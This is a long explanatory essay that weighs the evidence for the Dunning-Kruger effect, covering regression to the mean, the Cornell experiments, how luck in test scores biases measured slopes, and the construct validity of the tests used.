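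People may also pull their guesses toward the middle because it is sensible to do so. Greenberg and Cobeta use darts as an example. If you have never played, you have no evidence about your skill, so your best guess is that you are average among beginners. If your first three throws miss, you should lower that guess only a little, because decent players sometimes miss too. After a hundred terrible throws, you should conclude that you are bad at darts. Between those points, a bad player who reasons well will overestimate their skill and a good one will underestimate it. Cobeta and Greenberg (2024) add in *Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?*, a shorter version of the report, that pulling guesses toward the middle would be irrational if people knew whether they were among the skilled or the unskilled, but that is what they are trying to find out.

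Perfect reasoning would leave a larger gap than reporting a raw impression. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that people's impressions of how they did correlate with their scores at 0.3, with both in standard units. The bottom quarter averages 1.27 below the mean, so if people report their impressions unchanged, it overestimates itself by 0.7 × 1.27, or 0.89. But the impressions are mostly noise, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is only 0.3 times the impression. That guess rises by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, for each unit of score, so the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 0.91 × 1.27, or about 1.16.

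So the gap at the bottom has grown even though people's guesses have improved, with their average squared error falling from 1.40 to 0.91. These careful guessers look less self-aware on the usual plot than people who report their first impression, although Gelman's plot would show no average gap for them at any level of self-estimate.

To compare this idea with real data, Greenberg and Cobeta gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked them how many out of 100 random people of the same age and gender they would beat on an accurate IQ test. The bottom quarter guessed 63 on average and the top quarter guessed 70. The gaps were therefore about +50 and −18, almost exactly the same as those of the 45 Cornell logic students.

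The researchers then simulated people who guess somewhere between the average and their true level, and added 6 IQ points to every guess (0.4 of a standard deviation, the same bias as in the model above). Pulling guesses toward the average and adding a general bias was enough to reproduce the real trend line almost exactly, though here too the researchers could adjust both numbers to fit.

Greenberg and Cobeta doubt that their participants were entirely rational. Adults have had years of evidence about their own intelligence, so sensible people should have rated themselves further from the average than these participants did. The better-than-average effect is also hard to defend as good reasoning, because well-informed guesses about percentile rank should average 50. Some of the flatness, though they can't say how much, comes from luck in the test, whose scores they estimate correlated at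 only about 0.75 with general intelligence.

Supporters of this view also point to a similar pattern in physical attractiveness. Greitemeyer (2020), in *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, reports that less attractive people rate their own looks higher than other people rate them. The dual-burden account explains little here, because being unattractive doesn't stop anyone from recognising attractiveness. Regression plus a general bias explains the pattern for both attractiveness and logic.

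### Whether "regression" explains anything

Dunning's main reply is that calling the effect regression is "merely relabeling it". Regression follows from a weak correlation between guess and score, so the critics still have to answer his question, "Why is the relation so regressive?" If the correlation is weak because people can't tell good answers from bad ones, the critics' explanation also depends on a failure of insight.

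He is right that a correlation of 0.3 describes the data without giving a cause. McIntosh and Della Sala concede this in their reply to him, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022). They write that the regressive relationship shows that self-estimates are imperfectly related to ability but doesn't explain why, and that it doesn't imply any special lack of insight among the poorest performers.

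Replication Index goes further and argues that uncertainty about one's own performance fully explains the pattern. On this account, low scorers overestimate themselves because their scores are low, and anyone else who was equally unsure would do the same with a score that low.

Kruger and Dunning proposed the dual-burden account to explain why people at the bottom misjudge themselves more than people at the top. Equal uncertainty and a shared bias explain that difference without giving low scorers any extra handicap. Why people in general know so little about how they did is a separate question worth asking, but an answer that applies to everybody does not support the dual-burden account.

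However, the critics have assumed that uncertainty is equal and found that this assumption fits, which doesn't show that it is true. Low scorers could still have somewhat less insight than others, and Replication Index acknowledges that this is difficult to test because regression alone would produce the predicted pattern. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for such a difference with methods that don't rely on the size of the gap. Measuring skill on a separate set of questions helps only in part because, as McIntosh and colleagues note, it removes the regression caused by luck in the score but not by noise in the guesses.

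## The view that low performers lack insight

Kruger and Dunning conceded that regression would produce part of the gap on their plot, so they used the second stages of the grammar and card-puzzle studies to look for the lack of insight itself. Dunning has since pointed to evidence from gun clubs, exam halls and a resuscitation class. Much of this evidence doesn't depend on a shared-axis plot, but we still need to check whether equal uncertainty and general optimism would have produced the same results.

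### Knowing enough to see a mistake

According to the dual-burden account, most people taking a test pick the answer that looks best to them. A student with a mistaken idea of grammar picks wrong answers that fit the idea, so every answer seems reasonable and the student assumes that the test went well. The same lack of knowledge should also keep the student from noticing other people's mistakes.

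Kruger and Dunning limited the account to tasks in which people need the same knowledge to answer well as to judge an answer. This excludes many sports skills, since a basketball coach can understand the game without being able to dunk, and a bad golfer can see where the ball went. People also have to know enough to come up with a plausible answer, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. Even in school subjects, how much the knowledge needed to answer overlaps with the knowledge needed to judge varies. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* illustrates the account with students factoring quadratic equations, but a student can check a factorisation by multiplying it out, which is easier than finding it.

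In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning describes experiments in which people overlooked mistakes and omissions that they lacked the knowledge to recognize. Caputo and Dunning asked people to find words in Boggle puzzles, which are small grids of letters. On average, the players thought they had missed 18 words when they had missed 154, and their guesses weren't reliably related to the true number. In a study by Watts, Rush and Wright, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. The students caught 92 percent of the mistakes that the instructor saw in their use of gloves, but only 15 percent of those with swabs and 24 percent of those with cleaning solutions. Presumably they had learned the rules about gloves but not yet the others. General vagueness about their own performance wouldn't produce such differences between kinds of mistakes.

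But neither experiment compares good performers with bad ones. Suppose that nobody can see any of their own errors. Someone who got 17 of 20 questions right and someone who got 9 right would both expect a score of 20, overestimating themselves by 3 and 11. The low scorer's gap is larger only because they made more errors. Dunning could call this a dual burden, since the missing knowledge both caused the errors and hid them, while his critics could call it equal insight, since each person missed every error they made.

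Dunning sees little point in separating the ability to perform from the ability to judge performance. In Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), he says expertise helps people do both: "In real life, there is no separation." That may be true, but he still needs evidence that low scorers are worse than others at telling a good answer from a bad one.

### Grading other people's grammar

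Kruger and Dunning looked for this evidence four to six weeks after the grammar test, when all 17 students from the bottom group and all 19 from the top group came back to the laboratory. Each student looked at five classmates' tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as those of the whole class, and estimated how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The correlation between a student's five estimates and the real scores averaged .66 in the top group and .37 in the bottom group. The bottom group's estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the top group's by about 1.8.

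Regression plus a general bias does not easily explain this result. The graders were judging other people's tests, so optimism about themselves was not a factor. A grader who was too lenient with everyone would have raised all five grades and left the correlation unchanged. The low scorers were worse at telling good tests from bad ones.

The evidence is not very strong, though, because a correlation over five tests is a rough measure, the groups were small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Grading a classmate's answers is also close to taking the grammar test again, since you have to decide which answers are right. Kruger and Dunning wanted to demonstrate this overlap, so it isn't a flaw in the design, but we can't tell from the grades how much it contributed to the students' errors about themselves.

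Kruger and Dunning then showed the students their own tests and asked them to rate themselves again. The top group raised its estimate of its test rank from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to the true 89th. The bottom group went from about the 61st to the 65th, further from the true 10th, though this change was not statistically reliable. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the best students had stopped assuming their classmates did equally well, while the weakest students couldn't learn from good answers because they didn't recognise them as good.

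The conclusion about the weakest students is less secure. Both groups raised their estimates of their test rank, which could happen if spotting other people's mistakes makes everyone feel a little better about their own work. Kruger and Dunning tested each group's change separately, and a reliable change in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups changed by different amounts.

### Ten minutes of logic training

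The card-puzzle study had a stronger design, because Kruger and Dunning changed what people knew. After all 140 students had taken the test and rated themselves, 70 of them, picked at random, worked through a short packet on how to solve problems of this type. The other 70 spent about the same ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then went back over their own test, marked each answer as right or wrong, and rated themselves again. These are the self-estimates of the bottom quarter, who had solved 0.3 of the ten problems on average:

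| Self-estimate | Trained (19), before | Trained, after | Untrained (18), before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical ability, percentile | 55 | 44 | 55 | no reliable change |
| Test rank, percentile | 51 | 32 | 55 | no reliable change |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Luck in the test score can't explain why the two groups ended up so far apart, because the packet was assigned at random and nobody's score changed in between. Kruger and Dunning called this experiment the best "acid test" of their account. They argued that if low scorers overestimate themselves only because of regression, teaching them something after the test should not change their self-estimates.

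The critics need not accept that argument. Regression is strong when guesses are only weakly related to scores, and anyone who learns which answers were right will guess better. The training packet worked rather like an answer key at both ends of the class, and an actual key would have had the same effect. The trained students in the top quarter, who had solved every problem, raised their estimate of their test rank from the 78th percentile to the 87th. Kruger and Dunning themselves explain that the packet had confirmed these students' reasoning.

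Dunning has asked his critics why guesses are so weakly related to scores. The experiment does, however, establish part of the answer for these puzzles, which is that many students didn't know how to solve them. Comparing trained and untrained low scorers can't show whether low scorers are worse than other people at judging a given answer.

Kruger and Dunning also tried to measure metacognitive skill, using the right-or-wrong marks. The trained low scorers marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately and the untrained ones only 3.5. In a statistical analysis of the bottom quarter, these marks accounted for the whole benefit of training. But if a student has solved none of the problems, each answer they mark as right adds one to their overestimate and takes one off their accuracy score. The untrained low scorers believed they had solved 6.3 problems. If they had solved none, that would leave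 about 3.7 accurate marks, close to the 3.5 they achieved. For these students, the score for "metacognitive skill" measures nearly the same thing as overestimation, so it is unsurprising that one predicts the other. And a student who had solved all ten could get a perfect accuracy score by marking every answer as right.

Oddly, the trained students in the table lowered their rating of their logical ability from 55 to 44 just after learning how to solve such problems. Kruger and Dunning count this as an improvement because it brought the rating closer to the test score. But the students had taken the test before the training, so the score was out of date as a measure of their skill.

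### A hundred dollars for the right guess

Low scorers may know how badly they did and not want to admit it. To test this, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, gave people reasons to judge their performance accurately. At a shooting competition, 46 people took a ten-question test on gun knowledge and safety. Some, picked at random, could double their $5 payment if their average confidence in their answers came within 5 percent of their score. In a laboratory study with 57 students, some could win $100 by guessing exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had got right, and the experimenter showed them the banknotes. In another study, with 42 students, some expected a professor to interview them about their answers.

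None of these attempts made the low scorers more accurate, and nobody won the $100. The attempts at the shooting competition and before the interview even made them more overconfident about their rank.

These results count against simple boasting, but equal uncertainty predicts them too. An incentive can't give people information they lack, and the best students also failed to win the $100. The studies' bottom quarters also contained only about 8, 16 and 11 people, some with the incentive and some without, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

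Motivation may still matter in other ways. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) gave men and women a task with visual puns, then changed how relevant the task seemed to them before asking how they had done. The effect was weaker when the task seemed to say little about the person. Lack of insight alone doesn't easily explain this, because people who can't see their mistakes shouldn't see them any better when the mistakes matter less. Kruger and Dunning never claimed that lack of insight was the only cause, and listed motivation among the others.

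### Errors about oneself and errors about others

You can rank yourself too high by overestimating your own score or by underestimating other people's. To find out which error was responsible, Ehrlinger and colleagues combined the 1999 studies of logic, grammar and card puzzles with a study of a psychology exam. In all four, students had guessed their own score, the average score and their percentile rank. The researchers first worked out how the guessed ranks depended on the two guessed scores. Students ranked themselves about 1 percentile point higher for each extra percentage point they guessed for their own score, and about 0.56 lower for each extra point they guessed for the average. The researchers then replaced each guessed score with the true figure and calculated what rank the student would have given.

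| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, guessed / actual (%) | 66 / 33 | 83 / 89 |
| Average score, guessed / actual (%) | 70 / 61 | 74 / 61 |
| Guessed percentile on the test | 58 | 74 |
| The same, with the true own score | 28 | 79 |
| The same, with the true average | 63 | 80 |
| Actual percentile | 13 | 88 |

If the low scorers had known their own scores, they would have ranked themselves 30 points lower. Knowing the true average would have made their estimates of their rank slightly less accurate. Either correction would have made the high scorers' estimates more accurate. Ehrlinger and colleagues conclude that low scorers misjudge themselves, while high scorers also misjudge other people.

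This pattern would appear even if the two groups had equal insight. Both groups thought the average score was higher than it was, so correcting that belief raises everyone's estimate of their own rank. The estimates become more accurate for people who ranked themselves too low and less accurate for people who ranked themselves too high. Low scorers also misjudged their own scores by much more, but regression plus an upward bias predicts that too.

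Another result in the table fits the dual-burden account less well. As a group, the low scorers guessed that they had got 66 percent right and that the average student had got 70. In each of the four studies, they thought their marks were below average yet ranked themselves above the 50th percentile. They had some idea that they were behind, but it didn't show in the ranks they chose. This looks more like a general habit of choosing a rank above the middle than like blindness to one's own performance.

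### Confidence in a wrong rule

In one of the card puzzles, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the task is to pick which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The right answer is A and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Someone who thinks the answer is A and 7 may make the same mistake on every puzzle and score zero without feeling any doubt.

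*The hobgoblin of consistency* (Williams, Dunning and Kruger, 2013) studies people who consistently follow a wrong rule. Dunning gives an example from this work in which you invest £100 for 20 years at 5 percent interest, compounded every year. The sum grows by a factor of 1.05 each year, so you end up with 100 × 1.05²⁰, or about £265. Many people think that money grows in a straight line, so they add £5 a year and get £200. When the researchers asked people how likely each answer was to be right, those with this theory were quite confident, while those without a strong theory were more aware that they didn't know. Dunning writes that the Dunning–Kruger effect is most pronounced when people have systematic misconceptions about a task.

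People who use a wrong method can be as confident as people who use the right one, and equal uncertainty plus general optimism doesn't predict this. Suppose three people answer ten questions about compound interest. Ida compounds the interest, gets all ten right and expects ten. Jon adds the same amount every year, gets none right and also expects ten. Kim has no method, gets none right and expects two. Jon and Kim have the same score, so neither regression to the mean nor a bias that everyone shares can explain why their guesses differ. They differ because Jon wrongly believes that the interest is the same every year.

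McIntosh and Della Sala agree that a person who uses the wrong rule for compound interest, thinking it is right, can be overconfident for psychological reasons.

The example supports the dual-burden account but also narrows it. Kim is as unskilled as Jon but knows it. Jon can't see his mistakes because he holds a false belief, and people with low skill don't always hold one. We should therefore expect the most striking overconfidence on tests where many low scorers share a tempting wrong method. Experts may have this problem too. Dunning told Nautilus that experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but that when experts are wrong, they are even more confident than novices who are wrong.

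### The resuscitation class

Another of Dunning's cases needs no plot at all. Vnuk, Owen and Plummer filmed 95 first-year medical students in Australia as they performed resuscitation on a manikin. The students graded themselves on a six-point scale, once straight afterwards and once after watching the film, and an expert graded them on the same scale. By Dunning's count, 36 students failed. Only three of them recognised it before seeing the video, and only 17 afterwards. (In his 2011 chapter he writes that only three felt they had failed, which could mean three of the whole class.)

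These numbers could make the worst students seem blind to their failure even if no student had more insight than any other. Since 59 of the 95 passed, "I passed" is the safer guess for a student who has no idea how they did. If everyone guessed that, all 59 who passed would be right and none of the 36 who failed would recognise their failure. The students wouldn't need to be optimistic to guess this way. If a stricter examiner had failed 59 of them, the safer guess would have been "I failed", and the successful students would have seemed to lack insight. A count of unrecognised failures therefore depends on where the examiner sets the pass mark.

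The results for the whole class also suggest that the problem was general. Vnuk and colleagues measured the agreement between the students and the expert with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.03 before the video and 0.002 after it. If the students who passed had known how well they had done, the agreement should have been better. The video led more students to recognise that they had failed, but agreement with the expert did not improve across the class. Perhaps the video made students judge themselves more harshly but no more accurately.

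### Dunning's reply to the statistical critics

The most persuasive part of Dunning's 2022 reply to McIntosh and Della Sala is his argument that misjudgements have consequences whatever produces them. He asks what effect they will have when medical students start to practise. A patient in cardiac arrest is no better off if the student's misplaced confidence has a statistical explanation. He also accuses the two critics of ignoring most of the research since 1999, including corrections for unreliable scores, work by Feld and colleagues that measures skill separately, and models by Jansen and colleagues that allow for poorer insight among low scorers.

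People act on their beliefs about their own performance. In his 2011 chapter, Dunning describes an experiment in which Ferraro sold students insurance before a final exam. For 10 exam points, a student could buy a policy that would pay out 20 points if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. For 4 points, a student could buy one that would pay out 8 points for a finish between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The first policy covered twice as many people and paid a bigger profit, but twice as many students bought the second. More than 80 percent of those buyers finished in the bottom half, so their insurance gave them nothing. General optimism would lead to the same choices, but the purchases show that the students meant what they said about themselves.

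Another part of the reply is weaker. Dunning cites a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism. These people believed many myths about autism and knew the least. McIntosh and Della Sala object that the survey measures the same thing twice if its knowledge test includes some of the myths.

The two sides hardly disagree that the misjudgements are real. McIntosh and Della Sala answer that their main target was the popular idea that stupid people are too stupid to know it. The two sides still disagree about the cause, which a medical school would need to know. If the students who fail follow a wrong procedure that they believe is right, the school should teach them the right one, and they will then see their mistakes, as the logic students did. If all students are about equally unsure how they did, the school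 should give every student the examiner's grade, including those who passed.

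## Whether the test score is the thing predicted or a stand-in for skill

The medical students who got a D+ or lower on the exam had expected a B− on average, so they misjudged their grade. They may have misjudged their knowledge of obstetrics less, since a grade also depends on which questions come up and what the examiners choose to test.

Some studies ask people to predict their score on a particular test, so the score is the thing predicted. Other studies use the score as a stand-in for skill, so luck and the content of the test affect how well it measures skill. Kruger and Dunning did both, and the abstract of their 1999 paper reports that low scorers overestimated their "test performance and ability". People on each side of the dispute have often defended a claim about one with evidence about the other.

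### Predicting a score

Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index, points out that a test may be an unreliable measure of ability, but there is "no unreliability in manifest scores", meaning the scores people actually get. If a student predicted 80 percent and got 60 percent, the prediction was 20 points too high, whatever the student scores on a later test.

Schimmack applies this point to the early debate. In 2002, Krueger and Mueller objected to the Cornell studies on two grounds: that an unreliable test makes low scorers look less able than they are, and that the gap will shrink as scores rise whenever guesses follow scores imperfectly. Kruger and Dunning replied only to the first objection, arguing that unreliability could not fully explain the errors. Schimmack considers unreliability the minor problem, and thinks the reply convinced many researchers that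 regression had been tested and ruled out. The second objection would hold even if the test were perfectly reliable, because people could still be unsure how they had done on it.

Schimmack is right about people's guesses of their scores. He also doubts that unreliability matters at all when people estimate their result on a specific test. But the Cornell students also rated their general ability, and unreliability clearly matters for those ratings.

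Luck can make a prediction wrong even though the score contains no error. Ana, one of the eight people in the earlier example, has a skill of 9, loses two questions to bad luck and scores 7. Her guess of 9 is right as an estimate of her skill but two questions too high as a prediction of her score. If she guessed before the test, she could not have known about the bad luck. Her error shows no lack of self-knowledge, though Dunning can fairly say that errors like hers are real whatever produces them.

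### What luck does to the slope

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out what happens when researchers treat the score as a measure of skill. They define overconfidence as the skill people think they have minus the skill they do have. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can observe skill directly. They start with people who guess before the test, and assume that these people simply state how skilled they think they are:

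test score = skill + luck
self-estimate = skill + overconfidence
gap = self-estimate − test score = overconfidence − luck

Suppose Lou and Mia each have a skill of 12 and believe it is 13, so both are overconfident by 1. Lou has bad luck and scores 9, while Mia has good luck and scores 15. Self-assessment minus score is +4 for Lou and −2 for Mia. On the plot, Lou looks less skilled and more overconfident than Mia, although they are the same in both respects.

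The claim about unskilled people needs overconfidence to fall as skill rises. Feld and colleagues write this as a straight line:

overconfidence = α + β × skill + individual differences

Here β is the change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill. If β is 0, skilled and unskilled people are equally overconfident. If β is negative, unskilled people are more overconfident. The self-estimate is skill plus overconfidence, so it rises by 1 + β for each point of skill. If β were −1, self-estimates would not rise with skill.

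A researcher who has only scores and guesses will measure the slope of the gap against the score, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the score. If luck is random and unrelated to both skill and overconfidence,

Cov(gap, score) = Cov(overconfidence − luck, skill + luck)
= β × Var(skill) − Var(luck)

The variance of skill is the variance of the score minus the variance of luck. Substituting this and dividing by Var(score) gives

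measured slope = β − (1 + β) × Var(luck) / Var(score)

The second term is the bias. As long as β is above −1, the bias is negative and makes the relation between skill and overconfidence look stronger than it is. Feld and colleagues work out a case in which β is 0 and half the variance in scores is due to luck. The bias is then −0.5, so each extra point on the test goes with half a point less overestimation, even though skilled and unskilled people are equally overconfident.

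The bias disappears when β is exactly −1, as in Gaze's simulation, where the guesses are random numbers. If people know nothing about their skill, the slope is −1 whether the test is good or bad. Luck distorts the plot most when people know their own skill well.

### Guessing after the test

Kruger and Dunning's students guessed after taking the test, when they might already have noticed some of their luck. Feld and colleagues give the example of a student who knows whether the exam covered the right topics but not which blind guesses came off. They split luck into a known and an unknown part, and assume that people allow for the known part when predicting their score:

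self-estimate = skill + overconfidence + known luck
gap = overconfidence − unknown luck

Known luck now appears in both the guess and the score, so it cancels out of the gap. It still spreads the scores out, however, and this makes any real slope look flatter. The bias has two parts that can pull in opposite directions:

bias = −β × Var(known luck) / Var(score) − (1 + β) × Var(unknown luck) / Var(score)

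The table gives the measured slope when luck accounts for half the variance in scores.

| True slope (β) | None of the luck known | Half known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.20 |

If people know all the luck in their scores, the plot understates a real effect. If they know half of it, the measured slope in the second row is almost right, but only because the two errors nearly cancel. A researcher who measures a slope of −0.45 can't tell this case from one in which β is 0 and unknown luck makes up 45 percent of the variance.

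Taking a test may also change what people think of their skill. Feld and colleagues expect β to be closer to zero after the test, citing research by Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann in which feedback helped the least skilled in particular. The β a study measures may therefore depend on whether it collects guesses before or after the test.

A question about general ability works differently. A student who slept badly should predict a low score but has no reason to claim less ability. Comparing an ability rating with a test score therefore leaves all the luck in the gap, including luck the student knew about. Kruger and Dunning found that students rated their ability slightly higher than they rated their rank on the test. On average, they put their ability at the 66th percentile and their test rank at the 61st in logic, the 71st and 68th in grammar, and the 64th and 61st for the card puzzles. The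 students may have been allowing for bad luck, or they may have found it easier to think well of their general ability.

### How much luck the Cornell results would need

If β is 0, the measured slope is the negative of the share of the variance that comes from unknown luck. This allows a rough check of whether luck alone could have produced the Cornell results. The check works better with raw marks than with percentile ranks, because one person's rank depends on everyone else's luck.

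In the grammar class, the gap fell from +3.7 questions in the bottom group to +0.5 in the top group, while the actual score rose by 7.2. The slope is about −0.44, so unknown luck would have to supply 44 percent of the variance. That is high but believable for 20 questions. (In 2002, Krueger and Mueller used a difficult test on which people's scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.17, as Feld and colleagues note, so a test can be far worse than this.)

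Luck explains the results less well in the other two classes. The slope for the card puzzles is about −0.65, but the top quarter solved all ten puzzles and the bottom quarter almost none, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. In the logic class, the gap fell from +4.6 to −2.9 while the score rose by 7.3, a slope of −1.03, so luck would have to account for more than all of the variance. These slopes are imprecise because they use only the top and bottom groups of small classes, but the logic students' guesses seem to have had little to do with either their skill or their scores.

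A negative slope (β) doesn't show that the weakest logic students had less insight than the strongest, because equal uncertainty can explain it as well as the dual-burden account can. Feld and colleagues treat a negative β as the Dunning–Kruger effect restated in terms of skill, but this restates only the pattern, not its explanation. They still found a negative slope, though a smaller one, when they measured students' skill separately, a method Dunning calls a "smart technique". This result answers Krueger and Mueller's objection about unreliable tests, but it doesn't answer the objection Schimmack considers more important.

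### What the test leaves out

Feld and colleagues define skill as the ability to perform well on a given test. This includes anything that consistently helps a person on that test, such as fast reading or a knack for multiple-choice questions. The definition suits their mathematics, but it leaves open whether the test measures the ability it is named after.

Suppose the questions on a logic test are so wordy that the scores mostly reflect reading speed. A slow reader who expects 8 out of 20 and gets 8 has predicted the score perfectly and may still be an excellent logician. The guess and the score are both about performance on the test, so they can match exactly even if the test doesn't measure skill at logic. Repeating the test with new questions won't help if they are just as wordy.

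A guess about skill also has to be converted into the units of the test before researchers can calculate the gap between them. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, shows how much the size of the gap can depend on the conversion. In the 2020 study by Gignac and Zajenkowski, people rated their intelligence by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Box 10 became an IQ of 85, lower than about 84 percent of people. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 10 more likely means "a bit below the middle", around the 40th percentile, which is an IQ of 96. If their tested IQ is 84.5, they overestimate by half a point under the first conversion and 11.5 points under the second. Hiller has not tested what people meant by their answers, but the uncertainty makes the size of the gap doubtful. As Hiller notes, researchers can avoid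 the problem by asking people to estimate their test score, although they then learn about a score and not about intelligence.

### Construct validity

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Validity is sometimes easy to judge. An employer who hires workers with a block-moving test needs to know only whether the scores predict how well people do the job, and for a typing job a sample of typing may be enough. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is about harder cases, where no outside standard and no agreed set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested. Cronbach and Meehl call such a quality a construct, an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect to show up in their test performance. A test has construct validity to the extent that differences in scores reflect differences in that attribute.

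To investigate whether a test measures a trait, a researcher has to say what else should be true if it does. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of proneness to anxiety. People with high scores should seem tense to their friends, and their palms should sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Scores should have little to do with social class or career plans, because otherwise the test might be measuring academic ambition. Each prediction that comes true makes it more credible that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but no single correlation is enough to establish it.

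For the humour test in the first Cornell study, Kruger and Dunning reasoned that recognising what is funny takes a subtle knowledge of other people's tastes. But they scored students on how closely the students' own ratings of the jokes matched the comedians'. A student who disliked a joke but knew that a crowd would love it could show that knowledge only by giving a rating that didn't match their own taste. So the score may partly measure whether a student shares the comedians' taste in jokes.

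The jokes came from Woody Allen, Al Franken and a book of "really silly" pet jokes. Students who preferred one of these sources might have agreed well with the panel without any skill at judging individual jokes. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with tests of "empathy", in which a judge predicts how another person will fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis had shown that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so they were not good evidence that the judge could read a particular person.

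The comedians are also a weak standard. Kruger and Dunning measured the consistency of the seven comedians' ratings with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of raters, and reported a value of .76. For seven raters, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.3 between any two of them. Kruger and Dunning dropped the ratings of an eighth comedian, which did not correlate positively with the others'. Under the method used to score the students, this professional would have received about zero for the ability to recognise what's funny.

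Dropping the eighth comedian raised the panel's consistency from .72 to .76, but greater consistency doesn't make the panel a better judge of humour. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high consistency within a test can even lower its validity. They also point out that an outside standard may be no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test score the rating is supposed to check.

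Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this definition, the humour test is valid only if there is a single ability to recognise what's funny, separate from taste, and differences in that ability cause differences in how closely the students agree with the comedians. The study gives little reason to be confident that either condition holds.

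Some people in the bottom quarter may have been poor judges of humour who were badly wrong about themselves, and others may have had a reasonable idea of what is funny that the panel didn't share. We can't tell the two groups apart from their average gap of 46 percentile points.

### Right answers don't settle it

Kruger and Dunning saw part of this problem, and it was one reason they tested logic next. They wrote that humour lacks uncontroversial criteria, a difficulty they called the "criterion problem", and that people tend to define vague abilities in ways that flatter themselves. When students taking the logic test also overestimated their rank on it, Kruger and Dunning concluded that they had ruled the problem out.

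They had ruled it out for test rank, where the students knew exactly what they were estimating. The answer key determines the score, but 20 questions from a law school preparation guide don't fully measure "general logical reasoning ability", which the students also had to rate. A student can be good at following an argument in conversation and poor at law school puzzles.

Removing luck wouldn't solve this either. Researchers can adjust a correlation upwards to allow for unreliable measurement, but *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) argues that the result is still not a correlation between constructs. It estimates how the same tests would correlate without measurement error, and those tests may measure the wrong thing. More studies with the same kind of test would have the same weakness. Schimmack, who sees no unreliability in a score, argues in Replication Index's *Most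 published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) that a theory can pass repeated tests and still be false if the measures aren't valid.

The card puzzles are the clearest case. After the ten minutes of training, the bottom quarter marked their own answers about as accurately as the top quarter, and Kruger and Dunning wrote that "the incompetent had become experts". Cronbach and Meehl relay the point that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test may well measure intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of it. Nobody checked whether the Cornell students reasoned better about anything else afterwards. Ten minutes of training seems unlikely to improve logical reasoning in general by much, so the puzzles probably depend heavily on knowing one method.

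### What the plot supports

When people have predicted their score, a shared-axis plot accurately records their errors on that test, particularly in raw marks. It can show that the lowest scorers expected far more than they got, which matters to anyone who has to act on the result. But some of them, like Ana, were only unlucky, so the plot can't show that they are unskilled or would overestimate themselves next time.

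When the score stands in for skill, the plot can't show how overconfidence changes with skill, because luck affects both the score and the gap between self-assessment and score. A researcher needs a second test of the skill, on which luck is unrelated to luck on the first, and some evidence that both tests measure the ability people had in mind when they rated themselves.

In the card-puzzle study, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by more than five problems, which is an error whatever the puzzles measure. They also rated their general logical ability 42 percentile points above their rank on the puzzles. Some of that gap may be overconfidence, and some may be the difference between general logical ability and skill at this kind of puzzle.

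## What happens when skill is measured separately

Since 2002, psychologists and economists have used second measures of skill to avoid relying on a single test score, which is partly luck. They use these measures in different calculations, and the choice of calculation has also been disputed.

### One class and two tests

In a hypothetical class, skill has a variance of 60 and luck a variance of 40, so the scores have a variance of 100 and the test has a reliability of 0.6. The students predict their scores beforehand, so their predictions can't account for luck. The true slope of overconfidence against skill might be 0, meaning skilled and unskilled students are equally overconfident, or it might be −0.5.

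Students who score 10 points apart on the first test differ on average by 6 points in skill and 4 in luck. If the true slope is 0, the higher scorers are equally overconfident, but their extra luck still lowers the gap between their self-assessment and their score by 4 points, so the plot shows a slope of −0.40. If the true slope is −0.5, their overconfidence is also 3 points lower, so the gap falls by 7 points and the plot shows a slope of −0.70.

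One correction divides a slope by the reliability of the test. The reasoning is that a 10-point difference in score reflects only a 6-point difference in skill, so any change that comes from skill should be divided by 6 rather than 10. This works for the students' guesses. If the true slope is −0.5, guesses rise by 3 points for every 10 points of score, because skill adds 6 and lower overconfidence subtracts 3. Dividing 3 by 6 gives a slope of 0.5, and subtracting 1 gives the correct slope for the gap, −0.5.

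The same division gives a wrong answer when applied to the gap. The gap falls by 7 points, and dividing that fall by 6 gives a slope of −1.17. Only 3 of those 7 points come from skill. The other 4 come from luck in the score, which entered the gap through the subtraction, and the division magnifies them too. When the true slope is 0, the division changes the estimate from −0.40 to −0.67, so in both cases it moves the estimate further from the true slope.

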